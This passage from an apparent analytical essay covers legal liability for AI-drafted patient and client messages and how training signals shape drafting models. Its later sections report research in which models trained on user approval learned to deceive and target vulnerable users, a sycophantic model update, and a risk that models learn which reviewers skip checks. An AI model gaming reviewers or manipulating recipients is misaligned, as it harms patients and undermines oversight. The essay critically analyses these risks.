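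He could also sue the clinic for its own negligence. Somebody there decided to leave medicines out of the prompt for general questions, and somebody gave the doctor an evening list with thirty more messages. This claim probably describes what went wrong better than the claim against the doctor does, but it needs more evidence, including internal documents and expert testimony about how a clinic should set up such software. Lawton and colleagues call the doctor at the end of the chain a "softer target", so a sensible lawyer may well build the case around her and treat the clinic mainly as the source of money.

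A coach or therapist who works alone and pastes messages into a chatbot has no employer to share the liability. In customer service, liability falls mainly on the employer, since hardly anyone would sue an individual agent over a refund.

### The maker of the software

A claim against the developer normally relies on *product liability*, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. Lawton and colleagues describe such claims as notoriously difficult and expensive compared with ordinary negligence claims. The patient has to identify the defect in an opaque system. In England and Wales, the law on defective products dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware.

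American developers may have another defence. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, a drug company that has properly warned the prescribing doctor about a risk doesn't also have to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine may protect an AI developer from claims that it failed to warn, as long as the software's advice reaches the patient through a clinician. If a chatbot had given the man the same advice about ibuprofen directly, its developer would not have this protection.

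The doctrine assumes that the doctor is well placed to judge the product's risks. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that, with a language model, she is less able than the developer to detect a failure under normal working conditions. That seems right for general weaknesses, such as a tendency to understate urgency, which the developer can find by testing thousands of replies. The objection is less convincing for an individual patient, because the doctor can open the patient's chart and the developer usually can't.

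The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient could still claim that the product was defectively designed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product for such a claim, but the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. Since then, others have sued over chatbots that talk directly to users. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI, whose spokesperson answered that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The maker of a drafting assistant has an easier defense because a doctor approved the message.

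Contracts often strengthen that answer. A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) says that many vendor contracts broadly disclaim liability and require a physician to sign off on the output. Such a contract generally can't remove the rights of a patient who never signed it, but it can determine who pays in the end. Suppose a court awards the man $200,000 and finds the clinic and the developer equally at fault. The clinic might normally pay him in full and recover $100,000 from the developer. If the clinic had given up that right in the contract, it would bear the full $200,000. Lawton and colleagues warn that developers may also exclude such claims by clinicians.

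### The new European rules

European patients will soon find it easier to sue developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Patients don't have to prove the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

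Under the directive's recitals, software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and an AI provider counts as its manufacturer. The recitals exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. When a drafted reply gives harmful advice, the better reading is probably that the defect lies in the software that produced it. A developer might argue that the reply is only information, and a court will have to settle this.

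Several of the directive's rules would help the man with the ulcer:

- If his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or the link between defect and injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.
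- The developer's liability to him doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the doctor, also made a mistake.
- No contract can limit what the developer owes him.

The third rule matters most for drafting assistants because it stops a developer from using the doctor's oversight to reduce what it owes the patient. The developer could still argue that the product was not defective, since it was meant to produce drafts for a professional to check. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and after several years of published studies, developers should expect doctors to review drafts in a hurry.

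The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. A client could have a claim if a drafted therapy message made them seriously ill, but not if they only felt betrayed, as Hope did. Losing a refund would not be enough either, because financial loss alone doesn't qualify.

A hospital that builds its own drafting system, as the one in Cao and colleagues' radiation oncology study did, could face claims in Europe as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also become liable. Changing a few lines of a prompt probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, though removing safety instructions might.

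EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Assistants already on the market stay under the older rules, at least until an update changes them so much that they count as new products.

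The directive also leaves claims based on negligence to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring them back.

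### What courts have decided so far

There appears to be no published court decision about an AI-drafted message that a doctor, therapist or coach sent to a patient or client. *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, published by Sermo, a commercial network for physicians, calls the case law on AI in health care thin. It adds that in earlier cases about health record software, courts mostly looked at how the physician acted on the output. Drafted messages may have harmed people without leading to a published decision, because malpractice claims often settle and patients who don't know that AI drafted a message have no reason to mention it.

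The closest decided cases involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a document citing cases that did not exist. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a database of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings lists more than 2,200 incidents. In March 2026, New York adopted a model rule that judges can apply in their own courts. Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies that they reviewed any AI-assisted text.

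These cases suggest that courts will readily hold the signer responsible, but they involved invented citations, which are easy to check in a database and which opposing lawyers have good reason to look for. The ibuprofen draft omitted a warning, and its reader trusted it. Legal drafts can also have omissions, and Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough to catch them.

The best-known decision about wrong advice from a company's AI involved no human sender. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights totalling 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada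 refused the application.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because of a misleading statement by its chatbot. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

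This was a small-claims decision from British Columbia, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The case was simpler because no employee had sent the message, so the tribunal went straight to whether the company had taken care over its system. If an employee had approved the same sentence, Air Canada would very likely still have had to pay, but the parties might have argued over whether the employee should have known the fare rules. A company might then discipline the employee and let the system keep making the same faulty suggestion to everyone else.

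### Rules for doctors and therapists

American medical boards have mostly placed responsibility on the doctor. In April 2024, delegates from the country's medical boards adopted the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Law360 reports that the policy treats a failure to apply human judgment to any AI output as a violation of a physician's professional duties. The policy is not binding, but JD Supra notes that it matters because the federation's member boards regulate physicians.

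Individual boards take the same position. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) makes licensees legally and professionally responsible for any care decision that AI influenced. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* holds them responsible "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice", so a doctor is responsible even if the hospital introduced the tool. An American Medical Association framework likewise leaves responsibility for clinical judgment with physicians.

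The next round of rules may pay less attention to AI-drafted messages. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a working group to write model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. AI-drafted messages may fall outside that emphasis because a person formally supervises them, even when that person has only a few seconds to review each one.

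The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, restricts what therapists may delegate to AI systems.

| Task | May a therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Yes |
| Drafting messages about therapy logistics | Yes, if they contain no therapeutic advice |
| Preparing therapy notes | Yes, but recording or transcribing the session requires written notice and the client's consent |
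| Therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |
| Independent therapeutic decisions | No |
| Direct therapeutic communication with clients | No |

The table leaves out the most relevant case, a supportive message that AI drafts and the therapist approves. The act probably prohibits such drafts, although its list of prohibitions bars AI only from interacting *directly* with clients. Another section limits therapists to using AI for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which may include therapeutic communication, a term the act defines to cover written reassurance and empathy. On this reading, a therapist in Illinois could not have AI draft the condolences that Hope received, however carefully the therapist edited them. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping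 Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) also interprets the permitted uses as excluding therapeutic communications, and compares the act to recent efforts in Utah and Colorado.

Under the act, therapists remain fully responsible for whatever the AI produces in its permitted uses, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts peer support, so it would not have applied to Koko. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, and family doctors' drafts about back pain are not therapy in any case.

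Banning therapists from using AI to draft messages to clients helps ensure that clients get the attention they pay for, and it avoids arguments about whether a therapist reviewed a draft properly. But it also removes a tool that could help therapists with long waiting lists, and it prohibits drafts that a therapist would thoroughly rewrite along with those that nobody would read.

### Whoever signs, answers

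Medical boards have good reasons to hold the doctor who signs a message responsible for it. A patient knows whose name is on the message and doesn't have to work out which of several companies supplied the faulty part. The doctor is usually the only person who both knows the patient and can stop the message. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to read carefully, and the developer could still blame her. Doctors have also long signed letters that others prepared, and few people think this excuses them from reading what they sign.

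Elish (2019) describes the main danger of this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones*, arguing that people who operate automated systems can be blamed for failures they had limited control over, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made a serious mistake by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters. The doctor with the ibuprofen draft is in a similar position, since her screen showed a confident answer and no medication list.

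Lawton and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine, where they say that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks". They add that clinicians often feel personally responsible after an incident, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. A doctor who can't understand why the software went wrong may learn only to distrust it. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

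Which view fits a given case depends heavily on how much time the sender had. Suppose a physician answers 200 messages a week, or 40 a day, and starts each reply from a draft. If a proper review, including a look at the chart, takes two minutes, she needs 80 minutes a day. If she spends about 21 seconds per draft, as the Indian ophthalmologists did on drafts they left unchanged, she finishes in 14 minutes. A clinic that schedules half an hour gives her 45 seconds per message, so it has in effect decided that she will leave most charts closed, whatever its policy on careful review.

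The two-minute figure is an assumption, and many messages need less time. But drafting software can increase the time pressure if managers use the time it saves to assign more work. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes a panel discussion in which the cardiologist Haider Warraich doubted that health systems had any incentive to give saved time back to patients. Health systems may have just as little incentive to spend it on checking drafts.

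Forty-five seconds is enough to read a short message and notice dark stools, so the doctor in the example should answer for missing them. It's less clear that she alone should answer for missing the apixaban, and Elish's description fits better here. Checking the medication list took one click, and a careful doctor would have checked it for this patient. But because the clinic had left the list out of the prompt, she would have to check it for every message in which a medicine might matter, and the clinic had not given her time for that.

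### A fair division

*Beyond Automation* (2026) argues that responsibility can be shared without disappearing, provided that courts assess professional fault, organisational failure and product defects separately. For drafted messages, this would mean holding each party responsible for what it can control.

The sender would have to read the recipient's message, open the record when the advice depends on it, and refuse to send a draft she has no time to check. She would be responsible for errors that a competent colleague would have caught in the same time and with the same screen. This standard would not excuse the doctor who overlooked the stools.

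The deployer would have to provide enough time for review and measure whether people use it. It would also have to ensure that the prompt includes the facts needed for a safe answer, or at least that the screen shows which facts are missing. When the deployer's own choices make a mistake likely, courts should be willing to find the deployer itself negligent, and not only the employee.

The developer would have to test for omissions as well as false statements, tell deployers how often and how seriously its drafts fail, and warn them about uses the product can't support. Williams points out that rules for lawyers require them to understand AI tools without adequate evidence, and that the burden of producing that evidence falls on those least able to do so. A family doctor is in much the same position, because she can't run a trial of a drafting tool on her own inbox. *Artificial intelligence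 in clinical decision-making* (2023) argues that companies should share the clinician's duty of care because they set out to influence clinical decisions. At a minimum, companies should not be able to use a contract to pass on the cost of faults that only they could have found.

In the ibuprofen case, the doctor, the clinic and the developer would all bear some responsibility. The doctor missed an obvious warning sign, and the clinic left out the medicines and gave her too much work that evening. The developer's model received the words "very dark" and offered advice about heating pads. The patient shouldn't have to prove each party's exact share of responsibility before anyone pays him. He could recover the full amount from any party found liable, and the liable parties could then divide the cost among themselves, as the European directive already allows liable manufacturers to do. Lawton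 and colleagues also mention a proposal for insurance funded jointly by clinicians and developers. It could pay patients sooner, but its premiums would need to reflect each party's record. Otherwise, a clinic that allowed 20 seconds per message would pay no more than one that allowed two minutes.

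## Training an assistant whose readers give no feedback

The developer will probably never hear about the man with the bleeding ulcer. He read his doctor's friendly reply, took the ibuprofen and had no reason to complain about the message. The hospital that treated him probably wouldn't think to tell a software company. The clinic's software recorded only that the doctor had sent the draft unchanged. If the developer trains its next model on records like this one, the draft counts as a success.

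### Whose judgment each signal records

To improve a drafting model, a developer needs some measure of which drafts were good.

| Signal | Whose judgment it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft accepted or discarded | The sender's | Faults the sender did not notice |
| Edits | The sender's | The same faults, and the reasons for each change |
| Thumbs up or down | The sender's, when she bothers to click | Most drafts |
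| Handling time | The deployer's, that speed is worth rewarding | Whether the answer was right |
| Recipients' ratings | The recipient's | Whatever the recipient can't know, such as a missing warning |
| Later outcomes, such as a hospital stay | Nobody's | Which message, if any, contributed |

Acceptances, edits and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings all come from the sender, and developers have good reason to use them. A doctor who rewrites a sentence knows more medicine than most people a developer could hire to rate drafts, and she provides the correction for free. Training on her choices should reduce clumsy phrases, wrong dates and advice that no doctor would give.

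Ratings and outcomes are closer to what matters to the recipient, but they are harder to use. The customer with the broken kettle might give five stars because she doesn't know about her refund. Serious outcomes are rare, may come weeks later and usually have several causes. Patients who get a cautious reply may end up in hospital more often than others because they were already sicker.

### Rewarding accepted drafts

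Suppose a developer tests two ways of drafting on 1,000 portal messages each. One model always writes a complete answer. In 100 drafts it makes an obvious error, such as a wrong appointment date, and the doctors fix all those errors. In another 40 it leaves out a warning that the patient needs, and the doctors notice half of these omissions.

The other model makes just as many obvious errors. But in the 200 drafts where the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the prompt, it leaves a blank for the doctor to fill in. Only 10 of its drafts lack a needed warning. All these figures are invented.

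| Of 1,000 drafts | Always complete | With blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious error, fixed by the doctor | 100 | 100 |
| Blank, filled in by the doctor | 0 | 200 |
| Missing warning, noticed and added | 20 | 5 |
| Missing warning, not noticed | 20 | 5 |
| Accepted unchanged | 880 | 695 |

A developer that rewards acceptance will choose the complete drafts, even though four times as many patients miss a warning with them. The 20 harmful drafts are among the 880 successes, so further training reinforces them too.

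That further training also focuses on the wrong faults, because removing the 100 obvious errors would gain 100 acceptances, while removing all 40 omissions would gain only 20. If training removes only the obvious errors, acceptance rises from 88% to 98%, but the same 20 patients still miss a warning. If the doctors then relax and notice only a quarter of the missing warnings, acceptance reaches 99% and 30 patients miss a warning.

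If senders notice a type of fault with probability c, each fault of that type reduces the model's acceptances by c on average and reaches the recipient with probability 1 − c. Training on acceptance therefore penalises a fault least when it is most likely to reach the recipient. It can even reward replacing one fault with another. If senders notice 95% of false statements and 50% of omissions, a model that replaces a false statement with an omission gains acceptances, but the fault becomes ten times as likely to reach the recipient.

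A developer could instead subtract a penalty, k, for each harmful message sent. The drafts with blanks then score higher whenever

**695 − 5k > 880 − 20k**

which means that k is greater than about 12. A clinic that thinks one missed warning is worse than 13 extra edits should prefer the blanks, and most clinics presumably would. The hard part is counting the missed warnings, because they don't appear in the acceptance records.

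### The Dartmouth study

One way around this problem is to compare drafts with replies that clinicians wrote without seeing a draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They extracted 146,000 conversations, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply, from 610,000 portal messages sent in a rural health system between January 2020 and September 2024. Each conversation came with a summary of the patient's chart, including current medicines.

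From interviews with 11 clinicians and a close reading of 100 messages, they derived eight themes of clinicians' replies:

- empathy
- questions about symptoms
- questions about medicines
- medical assessment, such as explaining a test result
- medical planning, such as ordering a test
- logistics
- care coordination, such as promising to get in touch after the results
- contingency planning, such as "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage"

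They then measured how much a clinician would have to change a draft to arrive at her own reply. A small language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If there is some, that counts as an expected match (M). If there isn't, the clinician would have to add the sentence, which is an expected addition (A). Every draft sentence left over at the end is an expected deletion (D). The *edit-F1 score* combines the three:

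**edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)**

A score of 1 means the draft needs no changes, and 0 means none of its sentences match. Suppose a doctor would write five sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. She would add three and delete six, which is nine edits across 13 sentences, so the score is 1 − 9/13, or 0.31. The matching model agreed with human annotators on whether there was a match in 96% of 50 test cases. A second version of the score checks only whether the draft covers the same themes.

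Seegmiller and colleagues tested drafts against three sets of replies. For the first, four nurses wrote what they would include in replies to 300 real messages if they had unlimited time. The second contained the replies clinicians had actually sent to another 300 real messages. The third covered 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could safely send to commercial models and release in a public dataset.

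The researchers adapted three small open models in five ways. The simplest was a plain prompt. Two others added either a description of the eight themes or the five most similar past conversations to the prompt. Another was fine-tuning on 144,000 conversations.

The last method, TADPOLE, added preference optimisation to the fine-tuned model. Another language model wrote two versions of a drafted reply, one with more of a given theme and one with less, and training favoured the one with more. The preference came from the list of themes, not from a clinician or patient choosing between the versions.

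| Method | Score against unhurried replies | Score against replies as sent | Score on partly synthetic messages | Drafts with a question about symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Themes in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Similar past conversations | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2% |
| TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 29% |
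| Clinicians | – | – | 0.24 | 36% |

The model scores are averages over the three models. Seegmiller and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the plain prompt, but from a very low starting score. Larger commercial models did better on the partly synthetic messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 with the themes in its prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 with a plain prompt, and describing the themes lowered its score to 0.22.

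Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing. That is true if the alternative is to delete the whole draft and type the whole reply, but a clinician can also start from a blank page. The doctor in the example would then type five sentences, whereas with the draft she types three and deletes six. The draft saves her work only if deleting six sentences is quicker than typing two. About a fifth of the content in Gemini's drafts matched, or one match for every four deletions, so those drafts save effort only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the time it takes to write one. Deleting is probably that quick, but the clinician also has to read the draft.

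In Dartmouth's account of the study, Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on it, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if physicians edit less than 30% of it. The health system did not use the adapted models on live messages, so nobody has measured how much time they would save.

### How far clinicians differ

The 0.24 in the clinicians' row comes from a separate test, in which a physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages. Seegmiller and colleagues treated each clinician's reply as a draft for another, and these replies were about as useful as the best model's drafts. A model that doesn't know which clinician it is writing for therefore can't be expected to score much higher.

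When a patient wrote that over-the-counter drugs weren't helping with seasonal allergies, one clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, including ones about fever and shortness of breath, then told the patient to make an appointment and to call a nurse if the symptoms got worse. Clinicians differed especially over whether to tell patients what to do if they got worse. Some thought the benefit did not outweigh the burden on the patient.

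A low score therefore doesn't mean a draft is bad. Edit-F1 also counts every sentence equally. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Leaving out that question lowers a draft's score as much as leaving out "Thanks for getting in touch."

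### What past replies can and can't teach

Fine-tuning a model on past replies makes its drafts more restrained. With a plain prompt, 89% of the drafts contained a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan or instruction, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. After fine-tuning, the shares fell to 23% and 26%. Seegmiller and colleagues point out that drafts full of assessments and treatments could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment, so the drop is probably an improvement.

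The fine-tuned models still asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts. They had learned from clinicians, who asked about symptoms in 5% of the replies they sent. The nurses, who had unlimited time, asked in 23% of theirs. The models therefore seem to have learned to write like clinicians who are short of time. However, the two groups answered different messages, and the nurses' form had a separate box for each theme, which may have encouraged them to ask more.

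Some past replies are also bad examples for a model to copy. Some of the Dartmouth replies included stock paragraphs that told patients to call a Covid hotline. A four-word reply may have followed a long phone call that the portal did not record. Replies also don't show what happened to the patient afterwards, so training treats a reply that missed a bleeding ulcer the same as any other.

TADPOLE raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, which shows that developers can add what past replies lack if they know what is missing. Getting a model to ask the right question is harder. On the partly synthetic messages, TADPOLE scored 0.79 for symptom questions on the theme-level measure, which only requires a draft to ask something about symptoms. Drafts from every method matched the content of less than a tenth of the clinicians' symptom questions. The clinicians didn't always ask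 the same questions as each other either.

### Learning from edits

Because clinicians differ so much, Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to each of them. A clinician's own edits are an obvious source of data for this. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced CIPHER, a method that infers a written description of a person's preferences from their edits and adds it to later prompts. The person can read and correct the description, which isn't possible with preferences hidden in a retrained model. Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on email writing and article summaries, using simulated edits.

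*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out two limits of learning from edits. People edit only drafts that they find inadequate, so a system can't use edits to tell a good draft from an excellent one. The first draft also limits the quality of the final text through anchoring. The paper proposes a method that learns from texts people wrote on their own. For a doctor, these could be replies from before the clinic installed the assistant, which would show what she writes without a draft's influence.

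Developers can also fine-tune a model directly on users' edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to do this and finds that none is always best, though a simple combination of them worked best in two domains.

In medicine, edits have a more serious problem, because clinicians often add facts that the model never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 patient visits for which software had drafted a note from the recorded conversation. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one change with no support in the model's input. The clinician may well have been right, for example because she had seen a new test result, but a model trained on such edits learns to write test results that aren't in its input.

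To test this, Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, using what doctors had written about the same patients. Three small models trained on all the edits produced summaries that covered more of what the doctors had included but also contained more invented information. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, most of the improvement remained and the invented information largely disappeared. Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten hospital stays with those from untrained models. Summaries from models trained on all the edits were less well supported in eight cases, while those from models trained only on supported edits were at least as good in nine. Several of the researchers have ties to Abridge, a company that sells software for clinical notes.

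The same thing could easily happen with portal messages. Suppose the doctor corrects the ibuprofen draft to read "Please don't take ibuprofen with your apixaban." If the prompt had no medication list, a model trained on that edit may learn to mention apixaban to other patients with sore backs. If she adds "I've looked at your results", it may learn to include that claim in other drafts too.

Edits that add facts missing from the prompt are still useful to the deployer. If doctors keep adding medicines to replies about pain, the clinic should include the patient's medication list in the prompt for those replies. This change doesn't require training the model.

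### Training on approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a different weakness, because a model can win approval it doesn't deserve. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which could easily be missed in an average over all users.

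A milder version has since occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In the experiments on sales pitches and campaign statements described above, El and Zou found that training on a simulated audience's approval can also make messages more misleading.

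With drafting assistants, the sender approves each draft, so training rewards a model more for getting a draft past her than for influencing the patient. Williams and Carroll's result suggests that personalising drafts could be particularly dangerous. A model trained on which doctor reviews each draft and whether she accepts it could learn that one doctor never checks doses and another checks nothing after six in the evening. Nobody has shown this in a drafting assistant. Developers could reduce the risk by learning each doctor's tone and preferred length from her own writing, and not training on whether she accepts drafts.

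### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also publish rules for their models' behavior, and some cover people other than the user. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells a model to consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions. By default, the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". OpenAI has since revised the document, for example in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

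In OpenAI's terms, the doctor is the user, the patient is a third party, and the company that sets up the assistant is the developer. The patient's message reaches the model as quoted text, which has no authority. If he writes "please don't let a computer answer this", the model should treat that as information about him but doesn't have to obey it.

The default against misleading people protects recipients when instructions are vague. A manager who asks only for fewer cancellations hasn't told the model to lie, so it shouldn't invent a deadline for the woman with the photos. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that users and developers can override truthfulness with an explicit instruction. If the manager tells the model to say the offer ends today, the default no longer protects the woman. OpenAI warns that misleading others with a model's output may break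 its usage policies. It also commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation, but in practice her protection may depend on OpenAI finding out.

The rule on omissions is weaker for recipients. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information as a lie if the information would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". In the photo company's case, the user is the manager, who already knows that customers have 90 days to download their photos, so withholding the deadline from a customer who doesn't know it wouldn't meet that definition.

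Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude is meant to act for its principals (mainly the deploying company and the user) while still caring about other people's interests. Its standards for professional work include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf, much as one would expect of a nurse who ghostwrites for a physician. This standard matters for drafting because the constitution's honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere assertions, and a message in a doctor's name is arguably the doctor's assertion.

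These rules would have done little for the man with the ulcer, because the model wasn't trying to mislead anybody. OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is more relevant. Under it, a model should express doubt when that should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high, and ask for clarification when a wrong guess would cause serious problems. But these are the easiest of OpenAI's rules to override, because context alone can do it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants only the translated code in the output, and OpenAI counts a clarifying question as a violation. A clinic that asks for "only the reply" could override the rules in the same way, so it should give the model a separate place to write to the doctor.

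### Scoring drafts by the recipient's interest

A developer could score each draft by whether it leaves the recipient better off, rather than by whether the sender accepts it or the recipient likes it. In medicine, clinicians with chart access and enough time would rate a sample of drafts. At five minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take about 83 hours. A large developer could pay for that work, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

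The ratings would be noisy, since reviewers in the radiation oncology comparison described above agreed only weakly about whether a draft was correct. They might agree more on whether it made a dangerous omission, which is the more important question. The score would also have to penalize needless warnings. Otherwise the model would learn to end every message by telling the patient to go to an emergency department, and patients would stop taking that advice seriously.

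An easier step is to train on better examples. Four Dartmouth nurses wrote 300 unhurried replies, which are probably closer to what patients need than the replies clinicians sent between appointments.

### Questions, blanks and doubts

A model that lacks a fact can ask for it instead of guessing. The Dartmouth results show that a few lines in the prompt are enough to make models ask patients far more often. But waiting for the patient's answer can take a day, which is too long for some patients. "How long have your stools been dark?" would have been a better reply to the man than advice about heating pads, but he needed care that evening. A draft that asks about a possible emergency should also tell the patient what to do in the meantime.

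Asking the sender is quicker. If the software asked "Does he take a blood thinner?", the doctor would check the chart, though it would be even better if the software checked it before drafting.

When only the sender knows a fact, the honest choice is to leave a blank for it. A draft for Hope's therapist might have read "I'm so sorry about your dog. [Add something she has told you about him.]" The software could block the message from being sent until the therapist filled in the blank or deleted it. She might well have deleted it, but she would have had to notice that she had nothing to add.

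Where the blank goes matters a lot. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Valentine's card for her husband. OpenAI rejects a generic love letter with a space for his name and prefers that the model ask about shared memories. A condolence message with a space for the client's name would be just as generic. Blanks also don't help when the model doesn't realise a fact is missing.

Finally, the assistant could flag its doubts to the sender in a note above the draft, such as "He mentions very dark stools, which can mean bleeding." If the developer rewards notes that doctors act on and penalises those they dismiss, the model will learn to stop warning doctors who are in a hurry, who need the warnings most. The developer should instead check the notes against patients' charts.

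A doctor can dismiss most of the notes and still benefit from them. If each note takes five seconds to read and one in 200 stops a harmful message, doctors spend about 17 minutes reading notes for each harmful message stopped.

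## Auditing drafted messages

A clinic that wants to know whether warning notes or better prompts prevent harmful messages has to check a sample of what it sends. For each reply in the sample, reviewers need the patient's message, the draft, the reply as sent and the patient's chart as it stood that day.

| Texts compared | What the comparison shows | The ibuprofen case |
|---|---|---|
| Message and chart with the draft | Quality of the draft | No warning about the drug, dark stools ignored |
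| Draft with the sent reply | Effect of the doctor's review | No change |
| Message and chart with the sent reply | What reached the patient | The same two omissions |

Reviewers who see only the AI's drafts will count errors that doctors fixed before sending. If they see only the sent replies, they can't tell whether a fault came from the software or the doctor. Comparing the two shows how much the doctor changed, but a doctor may send a draft unchanged because it needed no edits or because she didn't read it.

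Clinics should also keep discarded drafts, to learn which faults senders notice, and replies written from scratch, to learn how often doctors make serious mistakes without AI drafts. In customer service, reviewers can use order histories and the company's terms instead of the chart to check whether customers whom agents refused a refund were entitled to one.

Someone other than the sender should check drafted messages for errors. In the July 2026 study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician lists any errors, including omissions, when approving an AI-written document for a patient. This takes little extra work, but she can list only the errors she notices, and she would probably have fixed those anyway.

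### Stanford's error checker

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic audit in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They collected 146,681 sets of patient message, AI draft and reply from Stanford Health Care's records, covering 11 specialties between October 2024 and January 2025. (The oncology simulation is by a different Chen.)

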